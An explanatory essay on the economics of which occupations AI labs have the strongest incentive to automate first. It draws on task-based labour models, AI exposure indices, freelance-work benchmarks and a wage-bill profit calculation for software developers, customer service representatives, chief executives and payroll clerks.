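# Which Kinds of Work AI Labs Have the Strongest Economic Reasons to Automate First

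## How a lab makes money from automating work

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They earn money by selling the use of those models, and much of what buyers want is work they would otherwise do themselves or pay someone to do. Handing an activity over to the model is called automation, while having a person continue to do it with the model's help is called augmentation. Labs sell both. Because computing power and research staff are scarce, a lab has to choose which kinds of work its models should become good at first, and its customers then choose what to use them for.

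### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks and seldom ask whether a machine can do a whole job. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", whereas a skill is something a worker has. An occupation is then a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker performs.

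The approach owes much to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* takes a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asking which of them a computer could do. Computers at the time could do any task for which a programmer could write down the rules in full, and the paper calls such tasks routine. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not routine, because people do these things without knowing the rules they follow.

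Their model expresses this as Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where Q is output, R is labour on routine tasks, C is computer capital, N is labour on nonroutine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together, so computing replaces routine labour one for one, and the wage for routine work falls when computing gets cheaper. The routine and nonroutine terms are multiplied, so more computing makes an hour of nonroutine work worth more. US data for 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. From the 1970s on, routine work shrank, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model accounted for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

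The distinction between routine and nonroutine work is no longer a good guide to what machines can do. Machines now drive in traffic and read cheques, and in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that AI models learn implicit rules from large datasets, which enables them to do much nonroutine office work. Analysing work by task is still useful. In the version that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, a firm compares what each task costs with a worker and with a machine, and chooses the cheaper. The firm still needs every task done, so a carmaker that automates welding must still have the brakes fitted. As machines get cheaper, tasks move from workers to machines one at a time.

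Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to more displacement, less reinstatement and weaker productivity growth. Because firms base the decision to automate on cost, they may also automate for very little gain. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the worry about "so-so automation", where the machine is only slightly better than the worker. The employer then saves a little money, but output hardly rises to make up for the worker's lost task.

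To apply any of this, researchers need a list of tasks. For the United States, they mostly use the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor. O*NET OnLine's *Overview* lists 923 occupations with full data and more than 19,000 task statements, which are grouped into some 2,000 detailed activities and, at the broadest level, 41 general ones. Studies of exposure (how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up) commonly start from these task statements.

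The database gives a limited picture of current work. It rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, not by hours spent. It also changes slowly. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, so many entries still rely on older surveys.

Four occupations illustrate how much the mix of tasks differs between jobs. O*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for software developers, and only a few are about writing or changing code. The rest include working out what users need, conferring with engineers, writing reports, supervising programmers and training people on new equipment.

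Payroll clerks come much closer to the old idea of routine work. They compute wages and deductions, look for discrepancies in time sheets, reconcile the payroll with bank statements, and file payroll tax returns. In the survey behind O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, 91 percent of respondents rated exactness extremely important, and 85 percent gave repeating the same tasks that rating. But clerks also answer employees' questions about tax and benefits. Customer service representatives spend their day answering questions of that sort. According to My Next Move's *Customer Service Representatives*, they give "basic or scripted information", handle complaints, keep records of each contact, and check that promised fixes were made.

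Chief executives set policy and direct an organisation within guidelines from a board. According to O*NET OnLine, their tasks include analysing operations to see whether a company or its staff are meeting their objectives. WVU's *Example Career*, a university page with the same job description, lists directing budgets and conferring with board members. A payroll error appears on a payslip within the month, but a bad acquisition can take years to look bad, and people may still disagree about whether the chief executive was to blame.

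### Automating a task and eliminating a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarked that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses this remark using the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer may spend the time on strategy, the service may get better and cheaper, and clients may buy more of it. Or there may be less legal work left to do and fewer lawyers doing it. The share of tasks automated does not determine which of these happens.

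The effect of automation on wages and employment depends largely on which tasks are automated. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and clients. The job gets harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall.

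How the tasks depend on each other also matters. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides limited time among tasks that are all essential. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the others, and labour income can rise. They conclude that exposure scores that simply add up risk across tasks overstate displacement when the tasks complement each other. This result applies to partial automation. Gans writes that the effect on wages is harder to predict once a machine could credibly do everything.

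Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats production as a sequence of tasks that a firm divides into jobs. Three tasks can be divided in four ways, and n tasks in 2^(n−1) ways. Broad jobs mean paying for skills that workers use only part of the time, while narrow jobs mean more hand-offs between people. When AI lowers the skill or time a task needs, the cheapest way to divide the work may change, and the tasks left to people may end up in jobs with new titles.

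A machine also doesn't have to copy a worker to take over part of the work. Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines had replaced many of a bank teller's functions, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Tellers moved toward customer service. The maker of a cash machine gets paid whether or not the bank lets a teller go, and a lab can similarly earn money from automating tasks even if no jobs disappear.

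### How labs train models and charge for them

A model first learns by predicting what comes next in passages of text. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The text includes software code, mathematics and prose in many languages. This stage, called pretraining, gives a model broad abilities but does not prepare it specifically for work such as payroll or customer service.

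Reinforcement learning comes later and is easier to direct at particular tasks. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model toward the attempts that scored well. The AI researcher Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, says that at the start of 2025 labs used pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the score. During 2025 labs added a major stage in which a program awards the score, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics puzzle. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says this stage produced so much capability per dollar that it used computing power meant for pretraining. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, says labs were then using it mainly for mathematics and code. Commercial judgement comes in when someone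 at the lab picks the tasks and writes the scoring rule.

Labs charge for finished models in several ways, each of which ties income to the model's work differently. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so heavy use raises the lab's costs but not its income. Software companies usually connect their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay per token, so the lab earns more as the model does more, and the customer pays even for failed attempts. Business plans often charge per seat, meaning for each employee with access. This pricing suits augmentation, since a customer who replaces an employee may cancel the seat. A seller can also charge per result, such as each customer complaint the model resolves. The seller then bears the risk of bad work, but both sides must first agree on what counts as resolved.

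### Two decisions and three kinds of checking

The order in which AI takes over work depends on what labs choose to train it for and what customers choose to hand over to it.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) explains how OpenAI's economists built GDPval, a test of AI models. They started from 44 of the occupations that contribute most to US output, identified the tasks that take up the most time in them, and turned these into 1,320 test tasks, which took professionals an average of seven hours each. GDPval measures models and does not train them, but OpenAI was probably thinking about where its customers are when it chose tasks by their weight in the economy.

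Customers have their own reasons to adopt AI or hold back. Tawil points out that leading lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which is a strong incentive to use AI wherever possible. But Tawil also notes that law, medicine and financial transactions will still need people to verify the output, and that regulations protect licensed professionals. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a measure of exposure to AI does not establish whether a firm will adopt AI or assign a particular task to it, or whether a worker will lose a job. The paper models only how a firm assigns tasks, choosing between people and AI systems based on cost and risk.

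Some customers appear to be using AI instead of hiring freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations and about 1.3 percent of Upwork postings, while video and animation made up 1 percent of conversations and 10 percent of postings. If people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, one would expect categories relatively common in ChatGPT to lose share on Upwork and relatively rare ones to gain it. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories followed this pattern. The comparison cannot prove that people made this switch, since the two datasets do not track the same people, and the study comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both sell services in this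 market.

Both decisions depend on checking, which can mean three things. The first is the automatic score in training, which the lab needs in bulk and at almost no cost per attempt. The second is the customer's check of a delivered output, done by someone who usually has no answer key and whose time costs money. The third is oversight, the ability of people or institutions other than the buyer and seller to notice bad work and stop it. Examples are a tax authority, a court, a professional body, or the person affected by the work.

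A kind of work can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, when a model writes a program that sorts job applications, the lab can score the code against a set of tests within seconds, and the employer can try the program on last year's applicants in an afternoon. But the people it wrongly rejects never see the code, and neither does anyone else outside the firm unless a regulator or a court asks for it.

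## Which jobs AI could do

Researchers usually estimate which jobs AI could do by judging each O*NET task separately, then averaging the judgements for each occupation to get its exposure score. A high score can mean that workers get faster or that they lose the work.

### How the standard scores work

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores that most later studies borrow or compare themselves with. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 O*NET task statements and asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of text-trained model behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for each task. Quality had to stay the same, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

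- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an ordinary chat window, can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone cannot halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it could.

Tasks that needed image tools had a label of their own, E3, which the authors merged into E2 for all their analyses.

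People and GPT-4 labelled the work separately. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and gave the rest to annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These annotators knew the models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and the researchers admit that this may have biased the annotators' judgement of unfamiliar jobs.

Three scores then turn the labels into a number for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks labelled E1. Beta adds half of the E2 share, because somebody still has to invest in the software. Gamma, which the 2023 paper writes as zeta, adds all of it:

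α = E1  β = E1 + 0.5 × E2  γ = E1 + E2

Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal weight, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0. Its alpha is 0.2, its beta 0.4 and its gamma 0.6. A researcher who counts jobs above 0.5 as highly exposed would include this one under gamma but not under alpha or beta.

The best-known results use beta. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. On the human labels, the share of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed is only 3 percent under alpha and 49 percent under gamma. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* that appeared in *Science* in 2024 leads with a similar range, from 1.8 percent of jobs when the model has a simple interface to just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included.

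So most of the measured exposure depended on software that did not yet exist, and no data can settle how much to count tasks that need such software (E2). In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the GPT-4 scores with weights on E2 from 0 to 1. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 went from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or from about 4 to 57 percent of the workers they counted.

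They also had seven newer models relabel the tasks, using a rubric updated for 2026 along with news articles and research abstracts. Six of the seven gave the direct label to more tasks than GPT-4 had. But they labelled only 12 to 24 percent of tasks as ones where added software or image tools would be both needed and enough, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent. In the version of the index fitted to observed use of Claude, the scores for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

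In 2023, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed better on totals than on particular tasks. Both gave the direct label to about 15 percent of tasks, and they agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task deserved it, but two raters assigning the label at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was 0.22 for alpha and 0.65 for gamma. They agreed much more about which work a language model might eventually affect than about what it could already do alone.

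### Patents, benchmarks, chat logs and theory

Other researchers have tried to measure exposure to AI without asking raters what AI can do. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from AI's progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a capability such as recognising images. They linked these capabilities to the human abilities that O*NET records for each occupation, and scored each occupation by how much it draws on those abilities. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of O*NET tasks, separately for software, robots and AI. An occupation scores high on Webb's measure if inventors have been patenting things that do what its workers do. Both approaches are meant to capture exposure to AI, but *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between them.

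*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined what people were already doing with a chatbot. The researchers sampled about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, plus another 100,000 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to activities from O*NET's list of 332 intermediate work activities, once for the user's goal and once for the chatbot's action. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the chatbot's action is to explain how.

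An activity counts toward an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of usage. The score then adds up, over all the activities in the occupation that pass this test:

completion rate × scope × importance

The completion rate is how often the chatbot finished what the user asked for. Scope is the share of conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. The final score is the average of separate scores for goals and actions. Writing, explaining and communicating scored well, while data analysis and image generation scored badly. The scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which is fairly close for two such different methods.

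Tomlinson and colleagues also publish averages for groups of related occupations. The group that includes customer service representatives scores 0.33, computer occupations (which include software developers) 0.29, financial clerks (which include payroll clerks) 0.24, and top executives 0.11. These scores roughly rank the four example occupations, but they reflect 2024 models and the people who used a free consumer chatbot. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that scores built from usage logs mix what AI can do with who uses the platform. A payroll clerk whose employer blocks outside chatbots doesn't appear in the logs, even if a model could do the work well. The usage threshold reduces this problem somewhat, because a very common activity gets no extra credit for being common.

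Schaal wanted an index that would not go out of date with each new model, and based it on Moravec's paradox. This is the observation that much of what people find easy, such as handling objects, is hard for machines, while some of what people find hard, such as mathematics, is easier for them. One explanation is that evolution had a very long time to perfect movement and perception and very little to perfect mathematics. If so, people should differ little in the old skills and a lot in the recent ones. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

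- how much people vary in their performance of the task
- how much digital data about it exists
- how far it depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot easily put into words
- how large an advantage the human brain has over neural networks at that kind of task

The index is the unweighted average of the four scores, each scaled so that a higher number should mean easier to automate. Management, STEM and science occupations scored highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with beta.

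I would not lean on this index very heavily, and neither does its author, who calls the results preliminary.

Schaal chose to weight the factors equally. The prompt used debugging software as an example of a data-rich task, which Schaal concedes may have raised the scores for technical work. Tacit knowledge correlates negatively with the other factors, and the paper describes its relationship with wages as positive in some passages and negative in others.

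The results for executives show how much the method matters. Management is at the top of Schaal's ranking, while top executives are in the lowest third of the groups that Tomlinson and colleagues scored. People probably differ a great deal in how well they run a company, which would raise Schaal's score. The score from Tomlinson and colleagues may be low because few people in 2024 were asking a free chatbot to do anything like that.

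### Exposure and pay

Older studies predicted that machines would automate low-paid work first. In a much-cited 2017 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the automation potential of occupations they felt confident about, then used a statistical classifier to estimate it for the rest. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief on these indicators, notes that the earlier measures pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while the newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The table shows how each index relates to pay.

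| Index | What it matches to jobs | Relation to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels for whole occupations | Earlier measures of this type point to lower-paid work |
| Webb, AI score | Wording of patents | Rises strongly with pay |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Progress on AI benchmarks | Rises strongly with pay |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Judgements of time saved | Rises with pay |
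| Tomlinson and colleagues | Activities in chatbot conversations | Barely related (correlation 0.13) |
| Schaal | Four factors from theory | Rises with pay, less clearly at the top |

The ranking of occupations changed mainly because the technology changed. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with older ones, holding the other measures and pay constant, exposure to language models was lower in occupations with high scores for robots, routine manual work and Frey and Osborne's automation risk. It was higher in occupations with a lot of routine office work. Language models can draft contracts, which earlier software could not, but they cannot lift boxes. Payroll clerks should rank fairly high on both the old and new measures, since their work is repetitive and done at a desk. The rankings may also differ because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while the newer studies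 mostly add up scores for individual tasks.

The scores from Eloundou and colleagues are strongly but not steadily linked to pay. Human raters gave a mean exposure score (beta) of 0.06 to jobs that need at most three months of preparation, 0.47 to jobs that need two to four years, and 0.43 to jobs that need more than four years.

Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a stronger link partly because they counted every occupation equally, regardless of how many people it employs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mouchel and colleagues sorted workers rather than occupations by pay, and the GPT-4 scores still averaged 0.18 in the lowest-paid fifth and 0.50 in the highest-paid. A more likely reason is that the Microsoft method matches broad activities. Retail sales workers score 0.30, as does the group containing baggage porters, bellhops and concierges,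 while computer occupations score 0.29. Retail sales workers and concierges spend much of the day answering questions, as chatbots do, but retail sales workers also have to be physically present in the shop.

### How much depends on the rater

Most of these indices now use a language model to rate the tasks, and the ratings vary by model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three recent models identical tasks and the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Agreement on the labels was as low as 57 percent, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study, reports that one model rated 3 percent of occupations as highly exposed and another rated 51 percent that way.

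Yin says the models' rankings of occupations "barely correlate with each other", so the disagreement is not just one model scoring every occupation higher. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found much more stable rankings in Britain. Nine models rated 1,100 combinations of a work activity and an occupational group, and the rank correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.92. But the levels were no more reliable than in the American study. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model.

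The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across the labels instead of a single label, so the ratings could reflect a model's uncertainty between two labels. They also used 25 broad occupational groups and weighted every model's ratings with the same set of workers' reports about which activities matter in their jobs, which makes the rankings more similar. It seems reasonable to trust the order of broad groups more than the position of any one occupation, and to be especially careful with chief executives. Averaging several models' ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement but, as Henseke and colleagues point out, doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

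Scores also change over time. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares how older and newer versions of two models rated the same tasks from 10,000 job vacancies. The older versions gave scores about 0.1 lower and ranked the roles somewhat differently. The widely used GPT-4 scores are older still. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how researchers use them, describes them as measuring what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023.

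### Giving models paid work

A more direct method is to give a model real work and judge the result, as OpenAI does with GDPval, a test built from professionals' most time-consuming tasks. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), GDPval's results show models near human parity on work common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration.

Their own test, the Remote Labor Index, produced a very different number. It consists of 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from people who had done the work on Upwork. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each has a written brief, input files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

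An AI agent (a model that can use software tools over many steps) gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained human evaluators compare it with the professional's version. The project counts as automated only if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and the work meets the brief at least as well as the human version. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

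A model can be good at the writing and research that many jobs contain and still fail to deliver a complete animation or a set of architectural drawings. This helps explain how models reached near parity on one test and 2.5 percent on the other within the same few months. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is 80 percent finished, whereas an exposure rating would credit a model that saved the freelancer half the time.

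The best score then rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21 percent. The 2023 exposure scores contain no dates, so no one could have used them to predict when this rise would happen.

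The index covers only some remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical labour or interaction with people, projects whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, and projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. These exclusions rule out most of the work of customer service representatives and much of the work of software developers. A chief executive's work would be excluded on at least two of these grounds. The index is therefore most informative about work that produces a file someone can open and judge.

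### What exposure says about order

Exposure scores are good at separating desk work from physical work but much weaker at ranking one kind of desk work against another. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates how well models could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between its measure and beta. When the comparison leaves out tasks that fail a test for physical work, the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of cases narrows, but this drop is large. Rai similarly concludes that the indices of Eloundou and colleagues and of Felten, Raj and Seamans to a substantial extent relabel how cognitive a job is. Webb's patent measure does not have this problem.

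Mouchel and colleagues tested the GPT-4 ratings against observed use of Claude. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed, the ratings were only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing the tasks people used Claude for from the rest. They scored 0.54 on a test where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1. The newer sets of ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67.

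The order can also differ between countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each task was economically feasible to automate in 124 economies, by any means, including ordinary software and robots. In the typical high-income country, the ranking of occupations was almost the same as in the United States, with a correlation of 0.95. In the typical low-income country, the correlation was 0.76. A task that is easy to automate in an office with digital records and connected systems may be impractical to automate in one that keeps its files on paper.

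The exposure scores give reason to expect AI to reach all four example occupations before it reaches roofers, but little reason to expect any one of the four to come first. The scores also don't measure how much money is at stake. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's exposure and the number of people who work in it, so two occupations with the same score can be worth very different amounts to whoever automates them.

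## How pay and headcount set the value of automating a job

An occupation's wage bill is its average pay multiplied by the number of people who work in it. It is a rough guide to what employers spend on that work, and so to what they might pay a lab for a cheaper way to do it. Only a small part of that money would reach the lab, and the share would vary between jobs.

### The lab's yearly profit

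A lab's yearly profit from automating part of an occupation's work is roughly

profit = N × w × s × k − R − F / T

- **N** is the number of workers in the occupation.
- **w** is their average yearly pay.
- **s** is the share of their working time that the model takes over.
- **k** is the share of the saving that the lab can charge for. The customer keeps the rest, some of which goes on checking the output.
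- **R** is the yearly running cost, mostly the computing power the model uses while doing the work.
- **F** is the fixed cost of training the model for the work and connecting it to customers' systems, and **T** is the number of years over which the lab spreads that cost.

Customers often pay for integration themselves. The cost still belongs in the formula, because a customer who has spent a lot on integration will pay less for the model.

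The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) provides N and w for the United States in May 2025. The other terms have to be guesses. The table below assumes that, in every occupation, the model takes over tasks that fill 20 percent of working time, the lab charges a tenth of the saving, running costs are a quarter of revenue, and the fixed cost is $500 million over five years.

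| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Lab's revenue | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $3.65 billion |
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $120.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Chief executives | 204,350 | $269,630 | $55.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.73 billion |
| Payroll clerks | 153,140 | $59,630 | $9.1 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.04 billion |

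The assumed running cost lies between two estimates for Anthropic. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, Part 2*, the company spent about $14.60 serving paying customers for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, while some analysts who include more costs put the figure closer to $40.

Payroll clerks rank last. Automating 4 percent of what developers do would save employers more than automating everything payroll clerks do. If the fixed cost rose from $500 million to $700 million, the lab would lose money on automating payroll work, while its return on automating developers' work would barely change.

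The order can change if s differs between occupations, as it surely does. If a model took over 80 percent of payroll work but only 5 percent of what chief executives do, and the lab still charged a tenth of the saving, payroll would bring in about $730 million a year and chief executives about $275 million. But payroll clerks would rank above developers only if the model could do almost nothing that developers do.

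These wage bills are too low in some respects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out the self-employed, overtime pay, benefits, and bonuses not tied to production. The missing bonuses probably matter most for chief executives. The figures also cover only jobs in the United States, although labs sell abroad too. A call centre in another country isn't counted even if it serves American callers.

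### Hourly pay and the single customer

A customer deciding whether to buy a tool compares its price with the value of the time it saves. The number of people in the country who do the same job doesn't affect that decision. Suppose a tool costs $200 a month and saves each user five hours a month. At average hourly pay, those five hours are worth about $648 for a chief executive, $356 for a developer, $143 for a payroll clerk and $112 for a customer service representative. An employer would buy the tool for the chief executive and the developer, but not for the clerk or the representative.

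A lab has to recover its training costs from all its customers, so it has more reason to look at an occupation's total wage bill. Chief executives earn almost six times as much as customer service representatives, but there are so few of them that their wage bill is less than half as large. A lab that trained a model only for the best-paid work would have few people to sell it to. Automating developers' work is attractive because they are well paid and there are 1.7 million of them.

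Hourly pay matters more to the lab when computing power is scarce. A lab that cannot serve everyone earns the most by serving the work that brings in the most revenue per unit of computing. Parekh writes that Anthropic contracts for most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for short-term capacity to fill gaps, so meeting a sudden rise in demand is expensive. An hour of a developer's work costs an employer three times as much as an hour of a customer service representative's. That favours automating programming unless it also takes three times as much computing, as it might for long tasks that need many attempts.

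### Fixed costs and scale

The best-developed research on fixed costs concerns computer vision, the recognition of things in images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues argued in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) that exposure scores leave out the cost of building a system good enough to use. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking the quality of food. A camera with a trained model could in principle spot spoiled ingredients, but automating the checks would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of developing, installing and maintaining the system.

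To find out how common such cases are, they went through O*NET's tasks and picked out 414 that occur in US businesses outside farming and that depend on looking at something. They surveyed people familiar with the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system that could match that accuracy. The estimate had several parts:

- engineers' time to build and maintain the system
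- data and computing for training, which rise steeply with the accuracy required
- regular retraining as conditions change
- computing for each use

The researchers added up these costs over a five-year life, discounting future costs by 5 percent a year and assuming that computing would get 22 percent cheaper each year. They counted a task as worth automating if the total was less than the cost of the workers' time. For firms building their own systems, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks.

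Most tasks failed because the firm was too small to spread the upfront cost. Svanberg and colleagues define minimum viable scale as the point at which a system's average cost falls to the cost of human labour. If the bakery's system cost a fixed $100,000 a year, a bakery would need about 35 bakers to break even. A company that sold the same system to hundreds of bakeries could easily reach that scale. The researchers also modelled systems shared across an industry or the whole economy. An AI lab can likewise sell one system to many firms, which is one reason to use the national wage bill in the profit formula.

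The 2024 study considered only systems that match a human worker on a task and replace the worker on it. In practice, firms can automate part of a task and keep a person for the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that this is often the best choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Firms therefore choose the share s in the profit formula partly on cost. A model that handles the easiest four-fifths of customer enquiries may be very profitable even if automating the last fifth would cost more than paying representatives to handle it.

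Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, built these fixed costs into a model of the whole economy, again using computer vision. They estimate that scale, the amount of work over which a firm can spread the fixed cost, accounts for about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's cost advantage over people. All other factors, including the cost of running the system, account for the rest. Their draft from two months earlier put scale's share at roughly three-quarters, so the exact number depends on modelling choices, but scale is the largest factor in both versions.

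The model projects that 23 percent of firms will have automated some vision work by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60 percent of workers. (This figure of 23 percent is unrelated to the 23 percent of pay in the earlier study.) Large employers adopt first because they have enough of the same work to cover the cost of automating it. The share of income that goes to workers falls at first, while firms can easily swap workers for AI, and recovers later as the work left to people becomes harder to replace.

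Labs that sell general language models have a different cost structure. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for a particular use. A lab pays for the general model once and can spread that cost across every occupation. It has to pay for customisation again for each kind of work, and for part of it again for each employer, because employers' records and software differ. A lab that wants to automate payroll therefore needs to recover only the cost of payroll's extra training and integration from the employers of payroll clerks.

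Renting also helps small customers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises research by Rebekah Dix and coauthors showing that cloud computing can turn a large fixed cost into one that varies with use. A baker can photograph a tray of fruit and ask a general model about it without training one. This still wouldn't save much labour, because the baker can look at the fruit in a second, which is faster than photographing it.

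Some survey evidence does not fit the fixed-cost account well. In August 2026 the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, asked service firms and manufacturers that had not adopted AI why they hadn't, and they cited cost least often. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use AI well. Hiring or training those staff is also a fixed cost, even if the firms did not describe it that way. The price of the model itself seems to hold back few of them.

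### Jobs with few distinct tasks

An employer who saves a few hours of someone's week usually still pays the whole salary, though the profit formula counts every hour saved as money saved. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that this gives employers a stronger reason to automate jobs with few distinct tasks. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million, including software, staff training and connections to other systems. If that task is the only one in the job that machines can't yet do, the firm can stop paying for the job altogether, but if 19 others remain, it still needs the worker after spending the same amount.

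Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. Roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and on long routes the job is mostly driving, since other people handle loading and logistics. A consultant researches, analyses data, prepares slides, coordinates a team and looks after clients, so the client still needs the consultant even if a model drafts the slides.

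A reader commenting on the essay argued that if firms wait until only one task is left before they invest, workers in jobs with many tasks could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs. Someone watching only wages or employment would get little warning.

Of the four example occupations, customer service representatives come closest to the kind of job Imas has in mind, because their enquiries are mostly scripted. Payroll clerks have a somewhat wider range of tasks but do most of them in the same few systems. Developers and chief executives do many different things, so by this argument they would be automated later.

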